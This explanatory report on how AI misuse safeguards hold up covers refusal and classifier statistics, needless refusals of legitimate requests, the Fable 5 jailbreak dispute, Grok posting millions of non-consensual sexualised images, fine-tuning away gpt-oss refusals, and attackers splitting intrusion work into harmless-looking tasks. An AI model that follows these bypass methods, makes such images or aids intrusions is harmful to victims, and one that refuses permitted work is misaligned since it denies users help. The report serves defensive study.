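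### OpenAI's image checks, separately and together

In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator with two sets of safeguards. The first blocked both prompts and finished pictures. The second added refusals by the chat model, which decides whether to call the image generator.

| Test prompts | Unsafe results, blocking only | Unsafe results, with refusals | Acceptable requests refused, blocking only | Acceptable requests refused, with refusals |
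|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| From automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Refusals prevented 36% of the unsafe results that the other checks missed in the first test, 19% in the second and 4% in the third. They therefore missed between 64% and 96% of those results, which is close to the hypothetical 80% in the example above. OpenAI did not publish a result for refusals alone. Refusals may have stopped many attacks, but mostly ones that the other checks would have stopped anyway.

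In the first two tests, the extra layer also caused more refusals of legitimate requests. With the red-teamers' prompts, it reduced unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points but increased needless refusals by 8.5 points. For prompts based on real-world use, needless refusals rose by only 0.3 points, probably because the acceptable requests in the first two tests resembled forbidden ones more than ordinary requests do.

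For Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI ran the prompt check and the picture check on the same forbidden pictures, so we can compare the share that both missed with the share expected if their failures were independent.

| Version | Missed by the prompt check | Missed by the picture check | Expected to get past both if independent | Actually got past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 22.8% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
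| Thinking | 52.2% | 23.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |

The two checks' misses were close to independent, probably because one check screens the words and the other screens the picture. In the instant version, 27 pictures got past both checks, compared with about 20 expected if the misses were independent.

However, the share of forbidden pictures that the checks missed depended on the version of the generator. The thinking version, which turns many harmful requests into safe ones, produced a forbidden picture in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% for the instant version. But the checks missed 12.5% of the thinking version's forbidden pictures, compared with 3.9% of the instant version's. As a result, 0.84% of attempts with the thinking version ended with an undetected forbidden picture, almost the same as the instant version's 0.87%. If the checks had missed only 3.9% for both versions, the thinking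 version's figure would have been 0.26%.

The generator had become more than three times as safe, but the whole service had hardly improved on this test. This is probably because the thinking version already handled the requests that the checks recognised most easily. A developer who improves one layer therefore has to measure the others again.

OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 suggest the same effect. Of the two models in that release, the one that produced safe pictures for more prompts (79.4% against 77.0%) also showed users slightly more unsafe ones (1.41% against 1.09%). Neither model's rate of unsafe pictures differed significantly from that of Images 2.0, so the evidence is weak.

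### Data filtering with circuit breaking

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered language models. Each safeguard was better against some attacks on the prompt. Filtering did better on average against an automated search for text that would bring out correct answers to the biology questions, while circuit breaking did better when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers. Across all the attacks, the combination was more resistant than either alone.

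Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Documents pasted into the prompt get around filtering but not circuit breaking, while fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking much faster than it undoes filtering.

An adversary who has the weights can use both bypasses at once, and doing so defeated every combination in the study. Combining layers helps most when defeating each one requires a different kind of access. A user limited to prompts can supply documents but cannot fine-tune the model, so the combination still protects a hosted service.

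### How long experts need to break a whole system

UK AISI tests complete systems and records how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. This measure accounts for overlapping failures because the experts have to get past every active layer. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose from minutes to several hours.

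The improvement applies only to some kinds of request, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's red team says developers have concentrated on a subset of misuse. Finding a jailbreak for requests outside that subset might take around 10 minutes. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

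Later results show no clear rise beyond several hours in the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak. In spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, explains in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies normally try to fix what the team finds and report back.

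The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. Penligent, a security company, notes that these jailbreaks kept working through long tasks with software tools and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

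These findings weaken one of OpenAI's arguments for layered safeguards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that safeguards along the chain can stop an attacker who has completed one of them. This works well if the attacker needs a new bypass for each step, but a universal jailbreak may work on all of them, so an attacker who gets past the first safeguard is much more likely to get past the rest. OpenAI has therefore tried to find such jailbreaks before attackers do, and reports using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on the search.

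FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, measuring attacks by their cost. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost of under $14,000, but it jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol may look better than UK AISI's because OpenAI had already acted on the institute's findings, or because FAR.AI's attacks were weaker.

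A well-funded group would not be stopped by needing several hours of expert work or $14,000, but either requirement could stop many people who lack the skill or the money, unless someone shares a working jailbreak with them.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released it to the public on June 9. On the same day, the company gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

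Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards around the public model. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers on requests and answers, and analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

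Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

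Negotiations followed, and on June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

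Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The tradeoff was more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. Within days, users complained about new restrictions on coding tasks. Anthropic replied that it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately in the following weeks.

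The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could fix a known weakness quickly, but it is little evidence of how the classifier handles attacks it had not been trained to recognise. FAR.AI's test, four weeks after the return, is better evidence of general resistance because FAR.AI tried a range of attacks. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the safeguards the government found inadequate on June 12 were already among the best available.

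### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considers the bypass minor because it gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. In its tests, many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5.

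Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported on June 15 that other cybersecurity experts had publicly urged the government to lift the ban. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report further jailbreaks, according to the magazine's later article, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

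Government officials saw Anthropic's conduct differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in the blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026).

Whatever the flaws in Amazon's report, there is also a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers got past some of those safeguards within days of the launch. The technique could do at least what their examples show, and on June 12 the government may not have known whether it could also bring out the model's more dangerous skills.

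The bypass looks slightly worse than "minor" under Anthropic's own rules. Its classifiers should allow many requests to find flaws that other models can find, but should block exploit development. The demonstration in Amazon's report therefore seems to have broken a rule that Anthropic meant to enforce, even if the result was harmless.

Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, before its suspension cut the testing short. The same testers had found 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. So Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but Amazon's technique was not the only one that worked.

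Anthropic's interpretation of Amazon's examples is more convincing on the available evidence. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which also chose to share the report with Moussouris, but others can easily check its central claim because they have access to the comparison models. The case for suspending the model depends more on what standard a safeguard should meet. No current model meets the standard that nobody can find a bypass. Anthropic thinks full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

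### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because governments and developers had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

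| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
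| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

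Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this rule, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if the examples in Amazon's report show everything the technique can do. The draft came out after the dispute, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that supports its side. But comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is standard practice in uplift studies. The harder problem is that an assessor can score only the abilities someone has already brought out with the technique, so the score may be too low if the researchers stopped early.

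The scale implies that the severity of the jailbreaks a layer misses matters more than their number. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 at CJS-1. A classifier that lets through dozens of minor jailbreaks could therefore be safer than one that lets through a single universal jailbreak, even though its attack success rate would be higher.

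A layer can also make a bypass less severe without preventing it. Data removal can reduce the capability an attacker gains from the model. Classifiers can limit a jailbreak to a few tasks or force the attacker to make many attempts. Rewards for private reports can keep a technique from spreading while the developer fixes the flaw. An attack success rate reflects few of these effects.

But because the scale compares a jailbreak with other tools, a developer's score depends partly on its competitors. FAR.AI found that attackers could jailbreak Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain for $24. If Grok can give the same help as a better-protected model, jailbreaking that model adds little and scores low. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for all developers, based on defences some already use.

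## Which safeguards have held once models were released?

Red-teaming shows what a limited number of testers can achieve in a limited time. After release, far more people use the model for far longer, and their version may lack safeguards the developer could have added. Cases so far include a hosted image service with weak safeguards, open-weight models whose safeguards users can remove, and hosted chatbots whose developers discovered serious misuse only after it had begun.

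### Grok's pictures of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. Requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

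Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find sexualised pictures of women among 525,000 of these images, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million such pictures, or 41% of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and put the share at 65%, or just over three million, counting sexualised pictures of men and children as well as women.

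Other counts are roughly similar. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a researcher who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, compared with about 8,300 an hour from the newspaper's estimate of 1.8 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

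The number of sexualised images of children is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few in the sample, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. But the Center's definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear, so some may not have met the legal definition.

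Much of this misuse required no jailbreak. Reuters reporters later sent near-identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one, so ordinary refusals would probably have stopped most of the plain requests that Grok accepted. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them, and cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

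### Restrictions on Grok

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most requests for bikinis, but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

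Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating pictures, often adding that the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised pictures produced |
|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

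In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters told Grok that they would use the picture to degrade the person. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second test came from a change to Grok or from chance. The reporters did not test requests for full nudity or explicit sex.

The restrictions worked much better at stopping public posting than at stopping the model from making the pictures. Limiting public posting still helps victims, because a picture posted under someone's own photograph can reach their friends and colleagues at once. But a user could make the same picture in the app and post it elsewhere. Checking the finished picture in every version of the service would have covered both routes.

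Later reports suggest that problems continued. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of a mid-January sample of user-generated Grok content. Some of that content may have shown imaginary adults, so it is weaker evidence of abuse than the Reuters tests. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit pictures of celebrities. Those pictures might have been made before the restrictions, but checking stored pictures could have found them.

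Regulators have been slower than X. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on January 12 and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By mid-October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Vergnolle notes that the European Commission's investigation, which began in January, was also unresolved in early December.

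The European Union now legally requires safeguards against this harm. Its ban on AI "nudification" has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban covers systems designed to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. The agreed text also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such pictures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A developer could therefore break the law by selling a general chatbot without these measures, even if it never intended the chatbot to make such pictures. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

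### Nudify apps and downloaded image models

Nudify apps turn the same abuse into a product. The user uploads a photograph of a clothed person, and the app returns a fake nude. Many run on adapted open-weight image models. The operator controls the whole service and earns money from the misuse, so it has no reason to install a prompt or output check. Any safeguard from the original developer has to be in the weights, which the operator can fine-tune.

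Ending this misuse usually means acting against the site's operator. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites that had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. Courts, payment companies, app stores and web hosts can make such a site harder to find and less profitable, but another operator can start a new one with the same model.

Grok made the abuse much more public. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. They estimate that Grok's account posted more than four times that many sexualised pictures of women in an average day. The forum's videos were generally far more explicit, so these figures compare volume, not total harm.

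Someone who runs an image model at home doesn't need an operator. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, reported in 2023 that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The IWF counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

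Casper and colleagues, citing the IWF's 2024 findings among others, say that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making such material. The safeguards around a hosted service can't stop this. Data filtering and concept erasure remain in the model after download, but fine-tuning reversed both within minutes in tests. X could reduce public abuse through Grok within days by changing its service, but the developer of a downloaded model has no similar control. Police can still investigate the people involved, and websites can remove pictures they recognise.

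### Refusals in downloaded language models

Refusal training has held up poorly in open-weight language models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. This takes little time or money, and other users can download the result. Some people have gone further and trained open models for malicious tasks.

A developer who releases weights therefore has to ask what the model could do with no refusals. OpenAI tried to answer this for gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, before releasing it in August 2025.

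### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with skilled staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This hypothetical attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a similar model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities remained largely intact. After further training, the model scored above the human experts' baseline on one set of long written questions about biological threats. The release version largely had this ability already, but it had scored zero because it refused to answer.

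They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, by training it with specialist data and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by training it on hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, tested without its refusals.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the biology tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with web access. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open models but would not substantially advance it.

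According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers accepted this evidence and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models, they did not fine-tune the others for harm, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they could test only the training methods and tools available at the time. An attacker can apply later methods to the same weights, which OpenAI cannot recall. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than three million a month.

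Filtering gpt-oss's training data had little visible effect. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, judging by o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly all the documents it flagged. A model trained on half as many papers on a subject can still learn most of the facts, since many papers repeat them.

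OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that the model was not capable enough to cause much additional harm, even if its safeguards were removed. That argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and with leading closed American models.

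| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The network attack, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected networks.

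Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks in these tests. The evaluators had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the table does not compare what the public could get from each model. Some users might get more hacking help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model whose classifiers blocked their requests.

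Moonshot then released K3's weights under a licence that, according to TechInformed, sets conditions on businesses that sell access to the model and on branding for large commercial users. A criminal who runs the model privately has little reason to comply, and Moonshot has no technical way to enforce the licence. Nor could Moonshot withdraw every copy of K3, whereas Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline during the dispute over its jailbreak.

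K3's lack of skill was the main limit on harm from the model, and that protection did not last long in Moonshot's open models. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test, even though the company had removed security material from its later training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

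Safeguards on the best closed models can therefore give defenders some months to repair software before similar abilities become freely available. The benefit depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs.

### A framework for open-weight releases

In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a framework for deciding when to release weights. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing the most dangerous version that someone could make from the model, instead of only the version the developer intends to publish. They would set stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones because the developer cannot add controls to an open model after releasing it.

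Before release, developers should try to break the safeguards by fine-tuning and editing the weights, and give outside auditors full access to do the same. They should also compare the model with tools already available. The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including modified versions | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Release the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
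| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

Staged release lets developers learn from use while they can still change their plans. For example, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

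Tse and colleagues regard filtering hazardous training data as one of the most durable defences, though not a sufficient one. They also want platforms that host models to check users' identities and monitor use, because the developer no longer controls access. These measures can help when a customer runs a model on the platform's computers, but they do much less once the customer has downloaded the weights.

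A developer using the framework has to judge how much risk society can absorb, and may have a commercial interest in the answer. Comparing each model with existing ones can also allow risk to rise gradually, because each release becomes the baseline for the next and small, acceptable increases may add up to an unacceptable one. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend for this reason.

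### Monitoring accounts over time

Hosted services also have account-level monitoring, which works after individual requests have passed the other checks. Developers look for patterns across a user's conversations and sometimes across several accounts. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and investigators can then examine it and restrict or ban the accounts.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private. The targets included healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude's refusal training did not prevent the operation. Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended this use of its service, and then built a classifier to find similar activity.

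Anthropic reported a larger case that November. It said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, while banning accounts and warning affected organisations.

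The second case is a real example of splitting a task into harmless requests, which checks on single exchanges can miss. In both cases, Anthropic acted after some victims had already been harmed, so monitoring limited the attacks but did not prevent them.

Monitoring can also expose coordination between accounts. In 2024, Anthropic described how Clio, a tool that groups and summarises conversations, had revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the company's rules. OpenAI, which also investigates linked accounts, said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting on them in February 2024.

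### The privacy costs of monitoring

Monitoring requires the developer to keep and link records of conversations, nearly all of them with people who have done nothing wrong. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal problems and relationships, and a year of such questions reveals much more than any one of them. The developer's staff could misuse these records, hackers could steal them, and governments could demand them.

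Mistakes can also be more serious than a blocked answer. Several weeks of a security researcher's ordinary work may resemble an attack, and a ban could cut the researcher off from their tools and past conversations. If the developer reports the account to the police, an innocent person may face an investigation.

Developers can reduce these privacy risks by deleting records sooner, limiting who can read them and having software remove personal details before an analyst sees a summary. Clio works partly this way. But investigators need to identify an account to ban it, and a shorter record makes slow attacks harder to detect. Some business customers insist that a developer keep no conversations, which protects their confidential work but leaves little to review later.

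Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids a hosted service's monitoring. That can be a good reason for a hospital with confidential records to choose such a model, but it is equally useful to a criminal who expects a hosted service to notice a pattern in their requests.

### Misuse that nobody counts

These cases are a poor basis for ranking safeguards by how many incidents each model has had. As with the count of terrorist plots, attacks that a safeguard prevented are missing, and so is successful misuse that nobody noticed. The number of known cases is

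known cases = A × (1 − s) × d

where A is the number of attempts, s is the share that safeguards stop, and d is the share of successful misuse that somebody detects and connects to the model.

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts with a hosted model and 1,000 with an open one. The hosted service stops 900 and detects half of the 100 that succeed, so 50 cases are known. The open model's safeguards stop none, and investigators trace only 1% of the misuse to the model, so 10 cases are known. The open model has ten times as much successful misuse but only a fifth as many known cases.

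This makes developers' threat reports hard to interpret. A company that publishes more cases may have more dangerous users or better investigators, or it may be more willing to publish. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of similar hosted models as an indirect guide to what people do with open ones. That could reveal common methods, but it would miss people who chose an open model because they expected a hosted service to stop them.

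Grok is unusually well documented because its account posted the pictures publicly, so outsiders could collect a large sample. They could not sample pictures made privately in the app. The fall in public images after January 8 is therefore good evidence that the restriction reduced abuse on X, but it does not show how many users moved to the app or another tool.

Comparisons in which only one thing changes are more informative than totals. The Reuters reporters gave several chatbots nearly the same requests, so the difference in responses cannot be due to Grok having more malicious users. Developers could similarly introduce a safeguard for some accounts before others and compare confirmed misuse in the two groups. Some misuse would still go undetected, but both groups would be monitored in the same way.
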